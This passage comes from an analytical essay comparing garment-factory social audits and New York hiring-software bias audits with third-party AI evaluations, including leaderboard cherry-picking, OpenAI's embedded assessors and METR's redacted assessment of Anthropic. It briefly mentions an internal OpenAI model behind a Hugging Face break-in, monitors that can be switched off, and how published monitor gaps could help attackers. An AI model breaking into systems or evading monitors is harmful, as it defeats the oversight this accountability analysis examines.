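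LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation's result depends on how widely the variants' scores differ, a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. This is correct. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so doubling the assumed spread doubles the gain. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new visitors vote.

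Singh and colleagues also tried it on LMArena itself. They entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap between them was ordinary noise.

A company that can publish the better of two scores benefits from random error. The margins of error were around 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies of a model would score about 20 points too high on average.

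LMArena's point about new votes is stronger, because a score raised by luck will fall as more votes come in. But variants also differ in quality, and the best of 27 may be the one that appeals most to LMArena's voters. New votes from similar people will only confirm its score. LMArena considers this a benefit, since the leaderboard helps companies find their best model. That depends on whether the votes measure what matters, and the version of Maverick that Meta tuned for conversation gives reason to doubt that they do. The software developer Simon Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for skipping over the cherry-picking, which he thought rewarded companies for gaming the leaderboard.

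The two sides also disagree about who could test many variants. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies could, and they saw no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024, that the policy was open to any developer, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

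The site, now called Arena, still lets developers test several variants and receive the results privately, under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 30, 2026). Arena marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which deals with the problem of lucky scores. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun, but a developer can still withdraw an unreleased model. Readers of the leaderboard don't learn whether a model was the only one its developer tried or the best of 27.

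The same choice would be more worrying in a safety evaluation. A company could have evaluators test ten checkpoints and release the one that did best on their questions, but some of that checkpoint's advantage would come from luck or a good fit with those questions.

### New York's audits of hiring software

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144. Under the law, an employer that relies heavily on certain software to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the software for racial and sex bias every year, and must post a summary of the audit online.

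The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio far below 0.8 complies as long as it posts the audit.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. A company that has posted nothing may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or may have an audit it doesn't want to publish. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants.

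Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8. Auditors in a companion study said that, in their experience, many if not most tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups. The researchers consider this consistent with employers hiding bad results, but they say their data can't prove it.

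Employers had a motive not to post an audit. A posted audit could supply evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, so lawyers might well advise a client to risk the fine.

In a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is compatible with the earlier result because a single audit contains many ratios. The earlier 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 each. If 9 low ratios in 386 were typical and scattered at random, about half of all reports of that size would contain at least one. Some employers do publish unflattering figures, so any shopping is far from complete.

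Gerchick and colleagues also saw little switching between auditors. They found audit reports from both 2023 and 2024 in 13 cases, and almost all of those used the same auditor twice. This is only weak evidence against shopping, because an employer that switched auditors and then posted nothing would not be among the 13. The researchers found no later report for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors also posted the new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier result.

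An employer that can choose the data may not need to switch auditors to get a good result. The law allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same software, so an employer can post an audit that includes hardly any data on its own applicants. When there are too few real records, auditors can use test data, and some audits used scores from a random number generator. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anything. Clients may have chosen not to publish failed audits, or the auditor may never fail anyone.

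In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible agency.

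The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose employer sells bias audits. The agency promised closer reviews and better handling of complaints, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. That refusal matters because a job applicant can hardly complain about an audit that the employer has kept secret.

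WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes the agency as generally more aggressive in enforcement under Sam Levine, who became commissioner early that year. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Neither step gives the agency a list of the employers that should have posted an audit.

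### ISO 42001

Companies that develop or use AI can also get a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for management systems published in December 2023. Certifiers check whether the company has AI policies, makes people responsible for them, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. They do not test whether a particular model is safe, so a company with an orderly process can pass even if that process leads to a bad decision.

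The International Organization for Standardization helps write the standard but issues no certificates, so a company chooses and pays its own certification body, much as a factory does for SA8000. The company also decides which of its activities the certificate covers. If it drops a strict certifier partway through and applies to another, its customers see only the certificate it eventually gets.

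National accreditation bodies supervise many certifiers, which should narrow the gap between strict and lenient ones, but a company that fails or abandons one application can still apply to another certifier. Nobody can say how often this happens, because there is no public count of failed and abandoned applications. An AI company may gain more from choosing what the certificate covers than from choosing the certifier. For example, a developer could honestly obtain a certificate for its customer-service chatbot and display it on a website that also advertises its most capable models.

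### Registers, assigned auditors and full publication

A public register of audits would be the cheapest remedy. Before starting work, the auditor would enter the client's name, the factory or model, the standard and the date. The findings could stay confidential, but anyone could see if a registered audit had no result. The auditor should make the entry, because a client that wants to hide a failure has an incentive to leave the audit out.

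If the register also showed who passed, shopping for a certificate would count against a factory. In the example above, a bad factory passes 20% of the time and a good one 90%, so a record of four failures and then a pass is about 900 times as likely to come from a bad factory as from a good one. The pass alone would have reassured a buyer, but the full record is strong evidence against the factory unless it can show what it repaired between audits.

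OpenAI did something like this informally in November 2026, when it named its four embedded assessors before they had finished their work. If one of them never publishes, readers will know to ask why. In METR's pilot earlier that year, by contrast, a company could leave silently.

A register would miss practice runs. A factory can hire a consultant to run a practice audit, and an AI company constantly tests its own models, so it can choose a version that does well on the likely questions before an outside audit begins. Registering every internal test would be impractical, so using questions the company hasn't seen is the better defence here too.

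A register would also omit the auditors whom a company interviewed and turned down. Each signatory of the White House accord could interview five candidates and hire the most accommodating. Assigning auditors, as researchers in Gujarat did at random, removes that choice. Companies have few AI evaluators to choose from now. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* discusses proposals for competing verification bodies, which could give them more. Even an assigned evaluator might test one version of a model after another until one passes, so the report should include the earlier attempts.

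Publishing every result would be the most thorough solution. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish all scores permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. But they accept that private testing has legitimate uses. A developer that must publish every embarrassing early result may also invite evaluators in later or less often. A fair compromise would be to publish nothing while a model is in development, then publish all the outside results for its earlier versions when it is released and explain what changed. Evaluators could leave out dangerous details, such as those about pathogens, and still report that a version had failed.

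Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send audits of their hiring software to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all in a public archive, and that old audits stay online. This would stop employers from replacing a bad year's audit with a newer one. An audit that an employer never sent in would still be hidden, so auditors should file copies too. The agency would also have to decide whose software the law covers, because an employer with a bad result could otherwise declare its software exempt and post nothing.

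## What insiders may say and what the public may read

Publishing every audit would stop companies from showing only the good ones. But a published report can still omit a danger if the people who knew about it were afraid to tell the auditor, or if the client kept the auditor's findings from the public. Garment factories have had both problems for decades. AI companies and evaluators now agree before the work begins on what insiders may tell the evaluators and what the public may read.

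### Interviews on the premises

A worker who leaves the sewing line for an interview knows that her supervisor has seen her go. The manager can't hear what she tells the auditor in a private room, but if the factory then gets a bad report, the manager knows which few workers to blame. She also has little to gain by speaking. The auditor leaves within a day or two, can't protect her job and will probably never tell her what came of the interview.

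The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, warns in its audit guidelines that workers talk less freely at work (Canning 2025, *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers*). Auditors commonly interview them there anyway.

Interviewing more people doesn't solve the problem. Suppose managers have coerced 60 of a factory's 100 workers, and only one in ten of those would admit it to an auditor on the premises. An auditor who interviews 20 workers would hear roughly one complaint, and one who interviews all 100 would hear six. Both would estimate that roughly 6% of workers had been coerced, and the second would be more confident in that wrong figure. If seven in ten would speak at home, an auditor who interviewed 20 workers there would hear roughly eight complaints, or about 42%, which is much closer to the true 60%.

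To meet workers at home, investigators have to work evenings and weekends, and they usually need an introduction from a group the workers trust, such as a union or a local workers' organization. This can bias the sample, since the group may introduce the people with the worst grievances. Investigators can reduce this bias by finding some workers in other ways and checking what workers tell them against documents.

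A union representative can pass on a complaint without revealing who made it, and will still be there after the auditor leaves. Workers who have a complaints system can also report a hazard on the day they notice it, as they later did under the Bangladesh Accord, a safety agreement between brands and unions. But many factories have no union, or have one that the managers control. The migrant workers in Canning's two Thai cases faced legal barriers to forming a union.

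### Hong Seng Knitting

One of those cases is Hong Seng Knitting, a Nike supplier with over 3,000 workers in 2020. When the pandemic began, Thai law allowed a factory to suspend work temporarily if it paid at least 75% of wages. Hong Seng's managers instead gave workers a pre-filled form requesting unpaid leave for the days the factory would be closed and stating that the leave was voluntary.

Kyaw San Oo, a migrant from Myanmar, refused to sign and asked for the 75%. The managers complained to the police about his social media posts. After a supervisor told him repeatedly that the company wanted him arrested, he fled to Myanmar with his wife and baby. The managers then extended the scheme to two days a week until December and called in the people who wouldn't sign, one at a time. Another worker, Hla Thein Aung, complained to the Thai labour department, which ruled that the form could not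 count as an agreement to go without pay. Hong Seng dismissed him that October.

Four organisations looked into the case, and their methods go a long way towards explaining their answers:

| Investigator | Who commissioned it | How it heard from workers | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker Rights Consortium | Nobody in the supply chain | Interviews away from the factory | Managers coerced workers into giving up wages |
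| ELEVATE, an audit firm | Nike | Not disclosed | Leave was voluntary, according to Nike |
| DLA Piper, a law firm | Nike and Georgetown University | It didn't contact them | Leave was lawful, according to Nike |
| Fair Labor Association (FLA) | The FLA, after a university complained | 102 interviews with current workers, 100 of them at the factory, and a survey of 537 at work | Mostly lawful, but in breach of several FLA standards |

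DLA Piper's assignment did not cover coercion or retaliation. Nike nonetheless announced that the review had again found all workers paid in line with local law and Nike's code of conduct. Neither Nike nor the two firms published the reports, so nobody outside could compare them with Nike's summaries. The little that is public about DLA Piper's methods comes from the FLA.

Nike told the Worker Rights Consortium that neither its own inquiry nor ELEVATE's had found any evidence of coercion. ELEVATE did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked it about the case. The FLA, which Nike helped found and partly funds, defends its "proven investigative methodology" and points out that it reached more workers than the Consortium did. It also says that its complaints process prevents it from telling an investigator how to work. The investigator it chose was a law professor who,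 according to Canning, had no experience of labour investigations.

Canning writes for Partners for Dignity and Rights, an American nonprofit that campaigns for binding agreements in place of social audits, and draws heavily on the Consortium's work. The labour department's ruling is better evidence than either, and it supports her on the central point. The FLA's larger sample doesn't refute that point, because the hundred workers interviewed knew what had happened to a colleague whom managers had reported to the police, and had reason to be careful about what they said. In February 2025, after years of student protests, Nike announced payments to the workers of twice what the FLA had recommended, though still less than the Consortium thought they were owed.

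### Hulu and V.K. Garment

Canning makes similar complaints about two other factories. At Hulu Garment in Cambodia, the dispute was over whether workers had knowingly given up their severance pay in 2020. The consultancy Impactt, which investigated after the Worker Rights Consortium, said they had. Canning thinks it implausible that workers living from payday to payday would give up money they were legally owed. That is a good reason to doubt a signature, but it doesn't by itself show how the factory obtained it.

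The accusations over V.K. Garment in Thailand are more serious because they concern the auditor's conduct. Canning says the inspection company Intertek wrote up one audit in three different ways, broke its promise of confidentiality to workers and seemed to try to discredit one worker's testimony in favour of its client. Workers have sued in Britain, but the case was still undecided when she wrote in June 2025. If her account is correct, the V.K. workers who kept quiet on the premises had judged the risk correctly.

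Lawsuits in Thailand and Britain are also the only reason these accusations can be so detailed. The lawsuits uncovered a large number of audit documents. Canning could compare these with what workers had told journalists, which isn't possible for most factories.

### Whose report it is

An audit report usually belongs to whoever paid for it. A factory that paid has little reason to show anyone a bad result, and a brand that paid may not want customers to know what it learned about its supplier. Workers seldom see even a summary of the report or of the plan to fix the problems auditors found. Cambodia is a partial exception, because a programme there publishes some factories' results.

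Keeping audit reports from workers also makes the reports worse, because the people who work in the building every day are best able to spot mistakes. If the auditors write that all exits were open, a sewing-machine operator who read the report could tell them that the managers had unlocked two of the exits on the morning of the inspection.

### Tazreen Fashions

Tazreen Fashions occupied an eight-storey building, with a ninth floor under construction, in Ashulia, an industrial area outside Dhaka. The company belonged to the Tuba Group, a Bangladeshi manufacturer, and made clothes for Walmart and other Western retailers.

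On May 16, 2011, an assessor working for Walmart inspected the factory and rated it "orange," meaning it had violations or conditions that Walmart considered high risk. The rating did not stop production, because under Walmart's rules a factory lost its orders for a year only after three orange ratings within two years. A second inspection in August 2011 resulted in a "yellow" rating, for medium risk, and Walmart wrote that it would inspect again within a year. After the fire, Walmart's spokesman could not say whether that inspection had taken place.

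The fire started on the evening of November 24, 2012, on the ground floor, where the factory kept yarn and fabric. Survivors said that when the alarm rang, managers told people to go back to their machines. All the staircases led to the burning ground floor, and the building had no outside fire escape. Some workers found gates locked and windows barred. Others broke through upper windows and jumped. At least 112 people died.

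Walmart said it had already stopped authorising Tazreen as a supplier, and that another supplier had moved work there without permission. It did not say when or why it had dropped the factory. Documents from the factory later showed that more than one of Walmart's suppliers had used it during the previous year. If Walmart dropped the factory because it was dangerous, the decision protected Walmart's supplier list but not the workers, who were still in the building.

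The orange rating was technically public, because a letter on the Tuba Group's website reported it, but the letter gave no reasons. A union or rival buyer who found it would have learned that someone at Walmart considered the factory high risk, but not whether the problem was the stairs, the wiring or the time cards. A list of faults would have given them specific changes to demand. Those demands might still have failed, since the workers already knew about the stairs and the bars and had no power to change them.

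The assessor at Tazreen noticed a high risk, and Walmart knew about it, so Tazreen is a poor example of an audit that failed to detect danger. The public could have found the verdict but not the evidence for it. Fourteen years later, readers of AI evaluations are sometimes in the same position.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

AI companies' employees are in a much stronger position than garment workers because they earn a great deal and can usually find another job. But they can still lose their current job, and OpenAI's staff had a reason to think about that risk in autumn 2026.

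On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni denied wrongdoing a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal until the week before.

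ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, relays Korbak's account that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR as the reason for firing him. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

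OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information the three had shared, or with whom.

Outsiders can't tell which account is true. An employee allowed to talk to an evaluator can still hand over something the evaluator doesn't need, and a company may reasonably dismiss someone for that. If the researchers are right, though, OpenAI punished people for helping an investigator it had invited. The effect on other staff depends less on who is right than on whether they can tell what is allowed. An engineer who has watched three colleagues leave and doesn't know which message or document was the problem will probably say less to the next evaluator. Staff need a written rule on what they may tell evaluators,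 and someone other than a manager to ask when the rule is unclear.

### What OpenAI's four assessors may examine

Five weeks after the letter, OpenAI announced its embedded assessments. The access it agreed to is wider than outside testers of its models usually had before, and it varies by assessor:

| Assessor | What it may examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected released and unreleased models and training checkpoints; relevant training data, test results and records of changes to training; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; conversations with researchers |
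| METR | A sample of checkpoints, of the model's recorded behaviour in training and tests, and of monitoring records, all from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their raw reasoning; selected alignment tests; many transcripts from earlier training and tests; documents setting out OpenAI's safety arguments |
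| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training |

METR can set its own priorities within that one training run. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

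Apollo was already complaining by December 4. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at a group called Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite answer. To OpenAI's credit, Apollo can complain in public while the pilot is under way, whereas a garment auditor who did so would expect to lose the client.

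### What they may publish

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo works under a similar rule, with a useful limit. According to its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both Transluce and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affected their conclusions.

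Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if it studies one for six weeks and finds something alarming. This is a large gap, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one. The full report, including these results, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on it. The committee oversees OpenAI and is independent of its management, but it is part of the organisation under assessment.

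The strictest rule bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI lists employee discussions and attestation among its general protocols for embedded assessments, so the rule doesn't apply only to Apollo.

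Relying on a company's attestation rather than an employee's remarks has some merit. An engineer may be wrong, or may be guessing about another team's work, and a company shouldn't have a casual remark published as a finding. An attestation also puts the company on record, so OpenAI can't blame a junior employee if it later turns out to be false.

But the rule makes good news easier to publish than bad news. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor covers every training run, and no document confirms it. OpenAI will readily attest to that if it is true. Suppose instead the engineer says that the team switched the monitor off for two weeks and kept no record. Apollo can't establish this independently, and OpenAI can decline to attest to it. Readers then learn that OpenAI refused to attest to something, but not what. If this happens often, the published interview findings will favour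 the company even though Apollo has reported honestly.

Asking for an attestation may also expose the source. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that the monitor was off, OpenAI may guess who told Apollo, since perhaps only four people knew. The engineer is then in much the same position as the sewing-machine operator whose supervisor saw her leave for the interview. Evaluators could reduce the danger by looking for documents first and by asking for attestations in batches that mix the sensitive statements with many routine ones.

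### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best example so far of what a long stay inside a company can produce, and of how little of it the public may read. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to nearly 140 working days of staff time, compared with a few days for an ordinary factory audit. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

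METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks into one score. That score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

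Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR also guesses that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Outsiders can check this part of the assessment least, and it has the most alarming implications, because a company whose AI speeds up the making of better AI may keep accelerating.

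Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. This ambiguity makes the loss worse, because readers can less easily rely on METR's interpretation alone. A second opinion from people who had not spent eleven weeks at Anthropic would be valuable.

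People still draw strong conclusions from the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without needing people, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong, but his readers have no way to work out by how much.

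One example suggests that outsiders who read the private evidence can notice when a public statement leaves out uncertainty. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement was true, but it made an open question sound reassuringly settled, and nobody without the private report could have noticed.

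### The case for secrecy

Garment companies rarely have a good reason to keep audit findings secret. A competitor gains nothing from learning that a factory stairwell in Ashulia is blocked. Brands sometimes want to conceal which factories they use, but an audit scheme could keep that confidential and still give workers the findings.

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than garment companies do. A description of how a company trained its model may be very valuable to a rival. Attackers can learn how to get past a monitor from a report that explains which kinds of misbehaviour it misses. Companies would also give fewer evaluators access if they expected their secrets to leak.

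Anthropic also argues that the evidence could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a safety argument, because if METR is right that AI research is accelerating, a detailed account of how would make the acceleration worse. But a company with no interest in safety would also want to keep that account from its competitors, so no one can tell from the argument which motive was at work.

The British House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted report on November 27, and the company refused on December 4. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was commercially very sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

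The committee's chair replied the same day (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case against publishing the material, but not for withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11, and added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic gave only reasons not to publish, and he had already stopped asking it to publish. A parliamentary committee can leak, and its members would need expert help to make sense of training data. Those are reasons to choose the reader carefully, but they don't justify having METR as the only outside reader. Perhaps a few technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute could also read the material, since the Institute already works with Anthropic on model safety.

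Companies could also set an end date for each redaction. Much of what would help a rival in November 2026 will probably be common knowledge in the industry a year or two later, particularly if the field is moving at twice its old pace. Publishing the evidence then would be too late to guide decisions about the models METR studied, but outsiders could still check whether METR had interpreted it well. Evaluators who expected that check would have another reason to be careful.

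### Disclosed and silent redactions

Readers can cope with missing evidence much better if they know it is missing. Suppose companies remove something important from 20 of every 100 evaluations. If nobody discloses the removals, a reader of any one evaluation has to allow for a 20% chance that it is seriously incomplete. If evaluators disclose every important removal, readers know which 20 to doubt and can trust the other 80 to be complete.

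This works only if readers know that the evaluator was free to speak. If a report contains no notice of redactions, the company may have removed nothing, or the evaluator may have had no right to mention what was removed. METR now avoids this ambiguity by beginning its reports with a summary of redactions. In its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, for instance, METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact and that the text describes every redaction important to the conclusions.

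Such notices vary in detail. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato replied to a question online by listing what had been removed: details of OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. The assessment of Anthropic is more detailed and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

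A company can also withhold evidence without redacting anything, so readers cannot tell how much is missing from the redactions alone. Anthropic's February Risk Report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a survey of how the company used its models, but gave readers only a summary of the results. METR, which reviewed the report, had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. METR wrote that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the report, and it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

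Redaction in garment audits is hidden almost by design. When an auditor moves a serious finding from the report into a separate email, the report's readers never learn that it was removed. If Canning is right about V.K. Garment, Intertek produced several accounts of one audit without telling readers of any of them that the others existed. Anthropic's treatment of METR was fairly open by comparison, because the public knows that most of the best evidence is missing and roughly what kind it is. But readers still can't tell whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. METR says it does, and for now there is no second outside reader to confirm it.

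## What happens after an audit finds a problem

An auditor can report a locked exit honestly and even publish the report, but the exit may still be locked a year later because the auditor can't make anyone unlock it. In Gujarat, too, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants the regulator was likely to punish.

### Nike's suppliers

Richard Locke, a political scientist then at MIT, obtained Nike's audit records to find out whether factories improve after repeated audits. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Locke, Qin and Brause analysed records covering more than 800 of Nike's suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. Although Nike had spent heavily on monitoring, nearly 80% of the suppliers it had rated more than once kept the same rating or got a worse one.

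Some ratings may have fallen because Nike's inspectors had become better at finding problems. Locke also had no comparison group of unaudited factories, which might have done even worse. But if audits alone were enough to fix factories, far more than a fifth should have improved over those years.

Conditions improved considerably where Nike also helped suppliers schedule their work and raise quality and efficiency. Locke and other colleagues compared two Mexican factories with similar audit scores. Workers at one earned more and had more say over their work. Its managers had trained them in several tasks and organised them into teams, and Nike's staff had worked more closely with that factory.

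Efficiency can shorten hours fairly directly. If a team notices a crooked seam after ten shirts, it has only ten to resew, and nobody has to stay late to fix the thousand that an inspector would otherwise have found at the end of the line.

Later research supports this. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) covers more than 300 Nike suppliers in 11 developing countries during a period when Nike promoted lean production, which relies on teams that catch faults early. Violations of labour standards, mostly on wages and hours, fell by 15 percentage points at factories that adopted it, relative to the trend at the others. Nike did not choose the adopters at random, so some may have had better managers to begin with. Health and safety did not improve, so a well-run factory may pay its workers correctly and still be unsafe.

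Buyers also give factories little reason to improve. Distelhorst and Locke estimated in *Does Compliance Pay?* (2018) that factories that came into compliance received about 4% more orders a year on average. For a factory with $5 million in annual sales and a 5% profit margin, that would mean $200,000 in extra orders and $10,000 in extra profit, which would hardly pay for a new fire staircase.

### Shorter hours and faster delivery

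A brand's compliance team tells a factory to shorten its working week, while the buying team asks it for lower prices and earlier delivery. Each request can be reasonable on its own, but the factory may not be able to meet both.

Suppose a factory can sew 1,000 shirts an hour, and the brand's code limits the working week to 60 hours, including overtime. An order for 240,000 shirts takes 240 hours, or four full weeks. If the buying team wants the shirts in three, everyone has to work 80 hours a week. The same thing happens if the brand keeps the four-week deadline but spends the first week deciding on a colour. An auditor who reads the time cards will record excessive overtime as the factory's violation, and the brand's late decision won't appear in the report.

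Price cuts have a similar effect. If labour makes up 50 cents of the price of a $3 shirt, a 5% cut is 15 cents, or 30% of the labour cost. The factory can't easily get its cloth or electricity for less, so managers look for savings in wages, overtime pay and repairs.

A factory that fails an audit on overtime and then gets another rushed order could turn the order down, but it may lose the customer. It could hire more people, but it may not need them next month. Or it could work the extra hours and hide them. According to texfash's *Social Audits Not Transparent Enough to Check Abuses in Garment Supply Chains*, Human Rights Watch found that aggressive buying, combined with little help with fixing problems, gives suppliers a reason to hire audit consultants and deceive auditors. An accurate audit can make the deception worse if the rushed orders continue, because the factory learns mainly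 that it must falsify its time cards more convincingly.

A brand that wanted to fix this could first check whether it had changed the quantity or date of an order after confirming it. If it had, it could extend the deadline or pay for the delay. The compliance team would need the power to hold up an order, which would make the team unpopular with colleagues responsible for stocking shops.

### Dropping the factory

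A brand's main threat is to stop buying. It has to carry that threat out sometimes, or suppliers will ignore the corrective action plan. But leaving doesn't make the building safer. When the Tazreen factory burned, its workers were still there, although Walmart said it had already dropped the factory. A factory that loses a customer also has less money for repairs. If it closes, its workers lose their wages, and some may end up in a worse factory.

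A single buyer often has too little influence to get a repair made. Suppose a factory needs a staircase that costs $200,000, and one brand accounts for $500,000 of its $5 million in annual sales. At a 5% margin, that brand's orders earn the factory $25,000 a year, so they would take eight years to cover the staircase. The factory may decide to lose the brand instead. If all ten of its customers insist on the staircase, the factory risks losing $250,000 in annual profit and will probably build it. Brands therefore do better to agree on repairs, stay while the factory makes them, and leave together if it refuses. The Bangladesh Accord later made such repairs enforceable.

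### How often AI companies respond in public

An AI company that gets a bad evaluation can retrain the model, add safeguards, restrict who may use it, or do nothing. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues searched for public evidence of such responses.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, and the researchers classified 211 of them as adverse. Each adverse finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and a possible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

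A response counted only if the company documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, and publicly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found such responses to 25 of the 179 findings and none to the other 154 (86%).

Companies didn't necessarily ignore 86% of the risks, because a company that fixes a fault quietly, or announces the fix without mentioning the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Quiet fixes certainly happen when evaluators report privately before a release, and a company may have a good reason not to tell attackers which weakness it has just closed. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the 154 they quietly fixed. If they fixed none, they responded to 14% of the significant findings, and if they fixed half, they responded to 57%.

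Governments responded a little more visibly. The Belfer Center counts 40 of the 211 adverse findings that governments took up in policy in some way, but only one case involved binding action. An evaluator who finds a serious problem today has to rely mostly on the company's goodwill or on embarrassing it.

### A survey of 16 employees

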